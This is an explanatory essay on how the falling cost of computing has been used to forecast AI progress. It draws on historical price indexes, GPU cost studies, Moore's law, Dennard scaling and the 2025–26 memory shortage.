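# The falling cost and size of computers, and what it says about the pace of AI progress

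## The argument from cheaper computers to more capable AI

Since at least the 1970s, people have used the falling price of computers to predict how fast artificial intelligence will advance, often starting with a comparison between an early machine and a recent one. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, for the US Army in 1945. It filled a room 30 by 50 feet, weighed 30 tons, drew 150 kilowatts and performed 5,000 additions a second, according to the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946). A companion press release (War Department, 1946) put its cost at about $400,000 including research, or roughly $6 million in today's money. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 (Apple, 2026), weighs 211 grams and measures about 150 by 72 by 9 millimeters (iFixit, *iPhone 18 Pro*). Apple's *iPhone 18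 Pro Technical Specifications* don't list arithmetic speed, but *iOS as Acceleration* (2025) gives 2.289 trillion operations a second for the chip in the 2024 iPhone 16 Pro, and *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) puts that chip's peak power draw at about 12 watts.

The 2024 phone does about 460 million times as many operations a second as ENIAC did additions, on less than a ten-thousandth of the power. About 13,000 iPhones, laid flat, would cover ENIAC's floor. At the 2024 speed and the 2026 price, adjusted for inflation, a dollar now buys roughly two trillion times as much arithmetic as it did with ENIAC. This estimate is rough. It is biased upward because ENIAC could run several additions at once, its cost included the research, and the phone's speed is a theoretical peak that everyday software seldom reaches. It is also biased downward because ENIAC's additions were simpler than the phone's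 operations and the phone's price also covers a screen and cameras. The contrast would be about as striking even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction.

### The inference in four steps

What does any of this have to do with intelligence? Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew the connection about as directly as anyone has. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

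1. The cost of computing has fallen at a steady rate for decades.
2. It will go on falling at a similar rate.
3. More computing per dollar yields more capable AI.
4. So the pace of AI progress can be read off the cost curve.

Premise 1 is about the past, so price records can settle it, and their history comes next. The ENIAC comparison isn't enough on its own because the argument depends on prices having fallen steadily, and two data points can't show whether there were long periods when prices stayed flat.

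Whether the fall will continue (premise 2) depends on why it happened. The engineering history of how computers shrank from room-sized to pocket-sized is therefore relevant, as is the evidence on whether anyone can project the trend forward.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already sufficient for human-level AI. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins' worth. Moravec had concluded the opposite in the early 1970s, when he tried to get a mainframe to do simple stereoscopic vision and found it hopelessly slow. If McCarthy was right, computing could get cheaper for decades without bringing human-level AI any closer. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a test of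 this premise because one can examine how it found its answers and what the hardware contributed. Estimates of hardware's share in AI progress are also relevant, as is how long it takes before leading AI can fit on a phone.

People have been acting on the argument's conclusion for half a century, so their forecasts provide a track record. The argument can also be compared with a rival method, which ignores hardware and extrapolates measured AI ability directly.

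Step 4 could mean reading either a pace or a date off the cost curve. The three premises are enough for a pace, but a date also requires a target. Moravec wanted dates, so he estimated how much computing it would take to do the job of a human brain, then extended the cost curve to the year when an affordable machine would reach that amount. In the mid-1980s, this method led him to predict that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough by about 2020 or 2030. An error in the brain estimate would change the date even if all three premises were true.

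### Operations, doubling times and logarithmic charts

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For AI the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is how many of these a machine can do each second. The two are easy to confuse. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the difference as one between a stock and a flow: FLOP is an amount of work, like miles driven, and FLOP/s is a speed, like miles per hour.

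Computers calculate by switching electrical signals on and off. ENIAC did this with 18,000 vacuum tubes, which engineers wired into circuits that could count and add. A transistor does the same job in a speck of silicon, and the iPhone 16 Pro's chip has about 20 billion transistors.

Premises 1 and 2 both describe exponential change, in which a quantity grows or shrinks by the same *percentage* each year. If computing power per dollar grows at an annual rate g, then after T years it is (1 + g)^T times what it was. The doubling time is the T that makes this equal to 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

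T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. At that rate, it doubles every 1.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.55 = 0.693 / 0.438). The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage gives 1.3 years, but it is only accurate for small rates. A tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln 1.55, or a little over five years, in line with the "roughly every five years" in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude and a trillionfold increase is twelve.

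The factor of two trillion between ENIAC and the phone is about 41 doublings. Over 80 years, that is one doubling roughly every two years, somewhat slower than Nordhaus's average for the first six decades.

Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over time. Computing per dollar grows about 6,400-fold in twenty years at 55% a year, but only about 190-fold at 30%. So a forecast can rely on premise 2 only if "a similar rate" means quite a similar one.

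Some forecasts assume that the trend will speed up, which is a stronger claim than premise 2. In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 article in The Christian Science Monitor, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared a cellphone with the computer that MIT had in 1965, which occupied its own building and cost $11 million in 2008 dollars. He found a billionfold gain in computation per dollar and predicted another billionfold gain over the next 25 years. A billionfold gain is about 30 doublings. The past doublings had taken 43 years, or about 17 months each, so the 25-year prediction required them to speed up to one every 10 months.

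Charts of computing costs nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal *multiples*. The step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, and a straight line is easy to extend, which is a large part of the argument's appeal. The scale also makes large differences look small. In Moravec's chart of machines and animals by computing power, each vertical division is a thousandfold increase, so a doubling takes up only a tenth of a division. A machine with half the power that a trend line implies would sit barely below the line.

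### What AI systems do with the operations

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a neural network as a model made of interconnected nodes, arranged in layers and loosely inspired by biological neurons, which learns patterns from data by adjusting the connections between nodes. The network's adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of those connections, are its parameters.

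Training sets a model's parameters. A language model, for instance, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a user's question.

Training and running a language model both take operations, in amounts that are fairly easy to estimate. By the rule of thumb in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4 on top of the 2 for making the prediction. Training a small model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which would keep the iPhone 16 Pro's chip busy for about 83 years at its theoretical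 peak. Running the finished model takes 2 billion FLOP per token, or about a thousandth of a second on the same chip. The phone could therefore run a model that it could not feasibly train, provided it has enough memory to hold the model.

Researchers compare the abilities of different systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A quiz show is also a kind of benchmark. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns that a high score does not always mean good performance in real use, especially when the test is narrow or easy to game.

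### Price, amount used and ability

People who argue from cheaper computers to more capable AI often fail to distinguish between the price of computing, the amount of computing used for an AI system, and the system's capability. Premise 3 links price directly to capability without accounting for the amount of computing used.

The amount of computing an AI program gets depends on the budget as well as the price. If computing gets ten times cheaper and a laboratory spends a tenth as much, its programs run on the same amount of computing as before. Something similar happened in AI research from 1960 to 1990. In the mid-1960s, by Moravec's account, defense money gave AI researchers access to $10 million supercomputers. By the 1970s they had only $1 million machines, by the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. The smaller budgets canceled out the falling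 prices, so the power available to an individual AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second), a level that Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. Then budgets stopped shrinking, and the figure rose to 10 MIPS by 1993 and over 100 by 1997.

Someone in 1965 who trusted the cost curve would have been roughly right about costs but wrong to expect AI programs to have a thousand times more computing behind them by the late 1980s. Moravec seems to have seen this. The abstract of his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) ties AI's performance to the pace at which researchers *get access to* faster hardware, which is a claim about the amount they use. This version of premise 3 is more defensible, but it requires a forecaster to know that amount as well as the price of a chip.

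Rising budgets can also make the amount of computing grow faster than falling prices alone would suggest. Companies have lately announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The iPhone 16 Pro would need about 1.4 million years to do that much arithmetic. Developers reached this scale by buying or renting enormous numbers of chips rather than waiting for them to become cheap.

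It is harder to determine how much ability extra computing adds. In 1946, ENIAC's sponsors said that the machine could carry out many "logical" operations but "cannot do creative thinking". Its first problem would have taken trained people 100 years of work by hand. With ENIAC it took two weeks, but the electronics ran for only two hours. The staff spent the rest reviewing the results and dealing with the details of operation, so a machine ten times as fast would have saved them less than two hours.

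Recent AI progress also has more than one source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training and from letting models use more computing while they work on an answer. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing in initial training. This evidence doesn't fully support either side of the argument over premise 3. Better techniques are the kind of progress McCarthy had in mind, but letting models use more computing to answer still depends on computing that somebody has to pay for.

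Even where more computing clearly helps, ability need not grow in proportion. Chess illustrates this well because players have numerical ratings. Moravec traced the best chess programs from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700, world-champion level, in 1997, and credited the rise especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. On average, each tenfold increase added about 270 points. This figure attributes the whole gain to hardware, though Moravec also listed a handful of good ideas and a growing store of openings and endings. To predict the pace of AI from the falling cost of computing, a forecaster would need a similar conversion for each skill and a guess at how much people will spend.

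## How the cost of computing is measured and how far it has fallen

Price records can show whether computing has become cheaper at a steady rate, but the answer depends partly on which measures of performance and price their compilers chose. These choices hardly matter over a century, but they can change the answer over five or ten years. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, encountered this problem when looking for recent prices. Data points wrong by a factor of a thousand still make a meaningful chart when the trend covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but the same noise would hide a few years of progress.

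### Choosing what to count

Transistors are the easiest thing to count, and Moore's law is about them. But people buy computers to do arithmetic, and a chip with twice the transistors isn't necessarily twice as fast. Counting operations per second comes closer to measuring what buyers want, although operations differ in size. Chips store numbers as bits (ones and zeros), and multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit ones.

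Economists often prefer to time computers on a standard set of tasks. The best-known sets come from SPEC, an industry body, and include jobs such as compressing files and playing chess. But the tasks have to change as computers improve. SPEC's 2000 edition includes a simulation of the forces between quarks, which nobody would have run on a computer in the 1960s.

Different tests can also give different results for the same machines. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared two sets of tests on 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar was rising 46% a year by one set and 27% by the other. Nordhaus asked the organizations behind the tests why the results differed and got no explanation.

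Measuring price also involves choices. A buyer pays for a computer once but uses it for years, so Nordhaus converted purchase prices into a cost per hour of use. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year and annual costs of 10% of the purchase price for interest and 10% for depreciation. On those assumptions, a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating costs. Studies of AI chips usually count only the chip's purchase price, leaving out electricity and the rest of the server.

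The choice of machines also matters, because the best machine on sale and the average one can improve at different rates. An average can、in turn, weight every model equally or count popular models more. Finally, researchers have to choose how to express cost. Most adjust prices for general inflation, some use unadjusted prices, and Nordhaus also measured the cost of computing in hours of work.

### From hand arithmetic to the personal computer

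Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from the abacus to the desktop computers of 2006. One unit of computing power is roughly what a person can do by hand, which means adding two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds or multiplying them in 80. Early commercial machines did little but add, so Nordhaus rated them by how fast they added. He rated computers built between the Second World War and about 1975 with a formula that combines calculating speed with memory and a few other features, and later machines by their performance on standard tasks. He then linked these measures into a single index.

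Small errors at each link in an index like this could compound into a large one. As a check, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Using a formula devised by Moravec, Nordhaus calculated that the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, which was close to the linked index's figure of 410 billion.

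The check also shows how much the result depends on the unit. On raw speed alone, the Dell is only about 46 billion times as fast as a person. The other factor of ten comes from the weight Moravec's formula gives to larger memory and longer numbers.

By this index, computing power grew about 2 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, and by a factor of about 73 trillion when measured in hours of work. The second figure is larger because wages rose much faster than prices. Nordhaus's abstract gives a slightly wider range for the overall gain, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

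Nearly all of this fall came after the early 1940s. Before the war, even the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the price of computing fell so slowly that Nordhaus can't statistically distinguish the trend from zero. The abacus was still competitive in 1946, when a champion from Japan's postal ministry used one to win four of five contests against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, although he can't rule out the years on either side. The figures from before 1945 are shaky, since only 12 technologies from before 1940 have both price and performance data that he considered reasonably reliable.

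After the break, computing got cheaper in every decade, but the rate varied widely around the average of 55% a year from Nordhaus's 2001 paper. In the 2007 version, computing per dollar grew about 24% a year between 1975 and 1985 and about 110% a year between 1985 and 1995. (These are ordinary percentages; Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which come out lower for fast growth.) Over a decade, the first rate makes computing nearly 9 times cheaper and the second about 1,700 times cheaper. So the premise that costs fell at a steady rate holds only loosely even for the second half of the twentieth century, and someone who extended one decade's trend into the next could have been wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

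Nordhaus couldn't explain the slow stretch, but the median machine in his sample had less memory in the 1980s than in the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers were changing the mix of machines. If so, some of the slowdown may come from which machines he sampled rather than from the technology.

Official statistics show a much slower fall. The US government's price index for personal computers fell about 25% a year, after inflation, between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing fell about 44% a year between 1990 and 2002. One reason for the difference is that government statisticians adjusted for features such as hard drive size but didn't measure how fast the computers performed tasks. Another is that computers had come to include a lot besides computing. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and most of the rest went on things like drives, ports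 and assembly, which probably weren't getting cheaper as fast.

Nordhaus thought the index, if anything, understated the fall in cost. Each test covers only what the computers of its day could do, so the index doesn't count the benefit of making new kinds of task possible. It also leaves out the cost and contribution of software.

### A slowdown in ordinary processors

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended his approach to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They matched SPEC benchmark scores with the chips' release prices and adjusted for inflation. Averaged over four SPEC measures, the computing that a dollar buys grew 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The paper reports these growth rates as base-10 logarithms, converted here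 to percentages.

That 3% is an average of very different results. SPEC measures both how quickly a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it can finish in a given time. Between 2015 and 2022, the number of whole-number tasks per dollar grew about 12% a year, but the cost of finishing a single floating-point task quickly rose about 15% a year. Modern processors have many cores, each in effect a separate processor, and extra cores help much more with many separate tasks than with a single one. Coyle and Hampton also suspect that demand from AI and the chip shortages after 2020 pushed up prices. The number of tasks finished in a given time is probably the better measure for AI, since neural networks consist largely of arithmetic that chips can do in parallel.

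Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates the start of the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", while the published version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), dates it to 2010. Their price figures support 2005 at least as strongly, since growth dropped from 57% to 23% a year then. Their method can't really distinguish between these dates, because they fixed the possible breaks at 2005 and 2015 in advance. Growth in the number of tasks that chips could complete in a given time, before dividing by price, did hold up until about 2015.

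The size of the slowdown also depends on which chips are counted. A growing share of computing is done on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were designed for video and games but turned out to suit neural networks. Nobody has good data on how large that share is, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs did 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grew 30% a year, computing per dollar grew 23% a year before 2015 and 21% after. If their share grew only 10% a year, growth after 2015 was 4% a year.

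Hampton (2023) wrote in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* that CPU computing had become 10 to 1,000 times cheaper in two decades, depending on the measure, while the official price index for semiconductors had fallen by a factor of three.

### The price of AI chips

Since developers train and run most large AI models on GPUs and similar chips, the price of those chips matters more for AI than the price of a desktop processor. The research group Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the FLOP/s a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, growing about 33% a year. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs commonly used in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the GPUs offering the best value in each month. Epoch AI cautioned that the faster rate for machine learning GPUs might partly reflect laboratories spending more on top GPUs over time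 rather than improvements in the technology.

That series gives a GPU that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions. In a newer series that starts in 2023, Epoch AI weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The formula for each quarter is:

performance per dollar = (sum of performance × units sold) / (sum of price × units sold)

Both sums include all the chips in the data. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits therefore scores the same as before.

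Epoch AI lists each chip's performance per dollar as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32.0 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which has a multiple of 2.33, so they got as much performance as $74.6 billion would have bought in H100s. They spent another $15.5 billion on Nvidia's GB200, which has a multiple of 1.76, for performance worth $27.3 billion in H100s. Google spent $1.6 billion on its own TPU v6e, which has a multiple of 5.88, for performance worth $9.6 billion. Together, these purchases provided $111.5 billion worth of H100 performance for $49.2 billion, a ratio of 2.27. For all the chips in the data, the ratio was about 2.3, up from 0.92 at the start of 2023.

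Google's TPU v6e accounts for about 3% of the money and 9% of the performance in this calculation, but its price isn't comparable with Nvidia's. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google designed the TPU v6e for its own data centers and for renting out, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. If outside buyers had to pay two and a half times that amount, the TPU would be no better value than Nvidia's GB300. Some of the apparent gap in technology is therefore a gap in profit margins, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The average could also improve only because Google bought more of its own chips, even if no chip got better or cheaper to make.

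Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The growth was uneven. The ratio had only reached about 0.98 by the second quarter of 2024, when the H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for around 70% of spending. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300, came to dominate the market, and performance per dollar began to double roughly every year.

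The 49% depends heavily on where the series begins and ends, because the data include just one change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A longer comparison gives some support for the 49%. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years. These figures are based on theoretical peak speeds, and the improvement for real programs may be quite different.

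### Number formats, memory and Huang's law

Besides doing arithmetic quickly, an AI chip has to hold a model's parameters in memory and move them to its arithmetic circuits. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly each of these capabilities improved across 102 Nvidia GPUs from 2007 to 2025. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size doubled only every 3.29 years, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the chip, every 3.41 years.

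If those rates continue, the arithmetic circuits will spend more and more of their time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. This is a reason to be wary of any cost series based on peak FLOP/s, because a program limited by memory bandwidth gets little benefit from faster arithmetic.

Launch prices rose as well, doubling about every five years, so the gains per dollar were smaller. 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew 41% a year, memory size per dollar 9% and bandwidth per dollar about 8%. Adjusting these figures for inflation would raise them by a few percentage points. They are less certain than the speed figures because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its top chips and the researchers had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the price analysis.

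The best-known claim about GPU progress, Huang's law, is much bolder. It is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and has several versions. Epoch AI's older study used an early one, a 25-fold improvement every five years. In 2024, Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing since 2016, or about 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares different kinds of arithmetic. The 2016 figure is 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the 2024 figure is 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that can double the speed when at least half of the numbers are zeros in a suitable pattern.

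Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four. Sparsity accounts for another factor of two. Without these two changes, the 1,000-fold gain shrinks to about 130-fold, or 84% a year. That is still faster than the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for 16-bit arithmetic across all the GPUs they studied. Part of the reason is probably that the 2016 starting point came just before Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits specialized for the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on.

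Smaller number formats are a real gain wherever a model works well with coarser numbers. The objection is more serious for forecasts, because this source of speed is nearly exhausted. A chip that already uses 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice more before reaching a single bit.

Epoch AI's practice of multiplying speed by the number of bits solves most of this problem. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, rather than the expected two times, so its score is about 55% higher when rated in the 4-bit format.

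The table puts the main estimates side by side, all as growth in what a dollar buys.

| Source | What a dollar buys | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computing power, whole computers | 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 |
| | | 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 |
| | | 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 |
| | | 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 |
| | | 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 |
| | | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 |
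| Coyle and Hampton | Standard tasks, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 |
| | | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 |
| | | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 |
| Epoch AI, older series | 32-bit FLOP/s, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit FLOP/s, Nvidia data-center GPUs (not adjusted for inflation) | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Memory size, same GPUs (not adjusted for inflation) | 2007–2025 | 9% | 8.0 |
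| Epoch AI, newer series | Bit-operations per second, AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 |

The rates for AI chips are close to those of the 1950s and 1960s and well below those of the 1990s. For CPUs, the rapid fall in cost had mostly ended by 2022. Anyone who argues from cheaper computing to better AI therefore has to specify the kind of computing, which for today's AI means the chips in the last few rows. Even for those chips, memory has been getting cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic.

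### The memory shortage of 2025–26

DRAM, a computer's working memory, and flash, which stores data when the power is off, have been getting more expensive since 2025. Prices of these memory chips rose 50% that year, according to figures in DW's *AI-fueled chip shortage drives up smartphone prices* (2026).

In *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), the market-research firm IDC attributes the shortage to AI data centers, which need enormous amounts of memory, especially the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The three largest makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved factory space to this more profitable memory and so made less of the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops.

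IDC estimated that memory makes up 15–20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10–15% in an expensive one, so a doubling of memory prices raises the total cost of parts by about that much. In December 2025 its analysts published scenarios in which average phone prices would rise 3% to 8% in 2026. A month later, Samsung's Wonjin Lee told Bloomberg that prices were going up and that the company might have to reprice its products. IDC expected Apple to cope better than most because it has large cash reserves and secures its memory a year or two ahead.

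By autumn 2026, memory prices had risen far more than in 2025. DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, 369% more than a year before, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

The research firm TrendForce expected memory prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter, though more slowly, with contract prices up another 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for flash (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Phone makers were running out of memory they had bought cheaply and were producing fewer phones, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), which drew on the same forecast.

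TrendForce doesn't expect DRAM prices to fall in 2027 either. It forecasts quarterly increases that start at 5–10% and shrink to 0–5% by the second half (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Together, these increases would make DRAM between 8% and 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. The shortage may get worse first, as industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters.

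Almost all of the increase in memory prices seems to come from makers raising their margins, not from higher production costs. Revenue is almost five times as high while shipments are nearly flat, so for production costs to explain the increase, the cost of making a given amount of memory would have had to rise more than fourfold in a year. IDC mentions no such rise. It describes demand outrunning supply and makers favoring the products with the highest margins, though the makers' own cost figures would be better evidence. A shift toward more expensive types of memory, which may cost more to produce, may also explain some of the increase.

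The distinction matters for the argument from cheaper computers to better AI, because a shortage is not evidence that engineers have become worse at making memory. A price raised by scarcity can fall again once supply catches up, and the memory business has a long history of booms and busts. But IDC's analysts think the shift of factory capacity to AI could be permanent, in which case phone buyers may have to wait a long time for lower prices.

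Epoch AI's price series can't yet show any of this, because it ends in 2025 and gives most chips a single price for their whole time on the market.

AI companies have to pay the market price for memory, whatever the cause. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the capital spending of the big cloud companies will grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If total spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory, including processors and buildings, would fall from about 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027.

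## Why computers shrank from rooms to pockets

Engineering made computing cheaper over the long run, mostly by shrinking electrical switches, though a shortage can make memory expensive for a few years. ENIAC's switches were vacuum tubes. A tube is an airless glass bulb in which a hot wire gives off electrons, and the voltage on a metal grid controls whether they reach the other side. The wire has to stay hot even when the tube is idle, and ENIAC drew about 8 watts per tube.

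Even so, tube computers quickly became more energy-efficient. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, gathered power measurements for computers from ENIAC onward and found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958. Designers had good reason to reduce heat because it made tubes fail, and the smaller tubes and lower currents that made machines faster also saved power.

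A transistor needs no hot wire. In the most common type today, a voltage on an electrode called the gate draws electrons into a strip of silicon beneath it, which lets current flow through the strip. Circuits of separate transistors used about a tenth as much power as tube circuits, according to Koomey and colleagues. But somebody still had to connect the transistors, and every joint cost money and could fail.

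The integrated circuit, or chip, eliminated most of that work by putting the transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. To print these circuits, manufacturers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light on it in the pattern of one layer of the circuit, and wash away part of the film to expose the silicon below. Then they etch the exposed areas, add impurities that change how well they conduct, or lay down metal, and start again with the next layer.

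One flash of light prints the whole pattern, so printing a million transistors takes about as much work as printing a thousand in the same area. Finer patterns therefore make transistors cheaper, as long as the equipment doesn't become too expensive. The finest patterns now require extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it, and one that Intel installed weighs 165 tons, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

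### What Moore predicted

Packaging makes up most of the cost of a chip with only a few components, so adding more makes each one cheaper, until there are so many that defects ruin a large share of the chips. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described this tradeoff in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He put the number of components per chip that makes each one cheapest at 50 and estimated that this number had been doubling every year. He expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975, and expected the cost per component to fall by 90% by 1970.

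Moore had based his forecast on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But the forecast held up well, and ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, tried to explain why. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he started from the roughly 65,000-fold growth that annual doubling implies for 1959 to 1975. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let manufacturers fit about 32 times as much into a given area. Together, these changes account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface.

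Designers can eliminate only so much wasted space, and Moore thought their cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. This was slightly cautious, since larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling every 1.7 years. The two-year rate then held for about three decades, according to Koomey and colleagues.

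Moore's law is often restated as a doubling of computing performance every 18 months. Moore insisted that he never said 18 months, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, and he was counting components rather than measuring performance. The popular version does fit personal computers, whose performance Koomey and colleagues estimate doubled every 1.45 years from 1981 to 2009. In his 1965 article, Moore predicted home computers and portable communications equipment, but he gave no rate for computing speed and made no forecast about machine intelligence.

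Koomey and colleagues point out that chip engineers used Moore's law as a target for their own rate of innovation, so it was partly self-fulfilling and not a law of physics. Its long success is evidence about what a well-funded industry could achieve with a particular technology, and that evidence weakens as the technology changes.

### Dennard scaling

Fitting more transistors onto a chip would have been little use if the heat had destroyed it. Moore had suggested in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974).

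Suppose that an engineer divides every dimension of a transistor by k, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, and divides the voltages by k as well. (The engineer also has to add more impurities to the silicon, by the same factor.) The transistor's resistance stays the same, and the other quantities change as follows:

| Quantity | Formula | New value as a multiple of the old |
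|---|---|---|
| Area | length × width | 1/k² |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | proportional to area ÷ insulator thickness | 1/k |
| Current | voltage ÷ resistance | 1/k |
| Switching time | voltage × capacitance ÷ current | 1/k |
| Power | voltage × current | 1/k² |
| Power per unit of area | power ÷ area | 1 |

With k = 2, four times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches twice as fast on a quarter of the power. The chip can do up to eight times as much work without getting hotter. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches, which is power multiplied by switching time, falls by a factor of k³, or eight.

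Dennard and colleagues checked the theory by building two sets of transistors, one with insulating layers 100 nanometers thick and the other with layers 20 nanometers thick, so that k was 5. When they divided the larger transistor's voltages and currents by five, its electrical behavior closely matched the smaller one's. Signals in the wires, however, don't speed up along with the transistors, because a thinner wire's higher resistance cancels the benefit of its being shorter.

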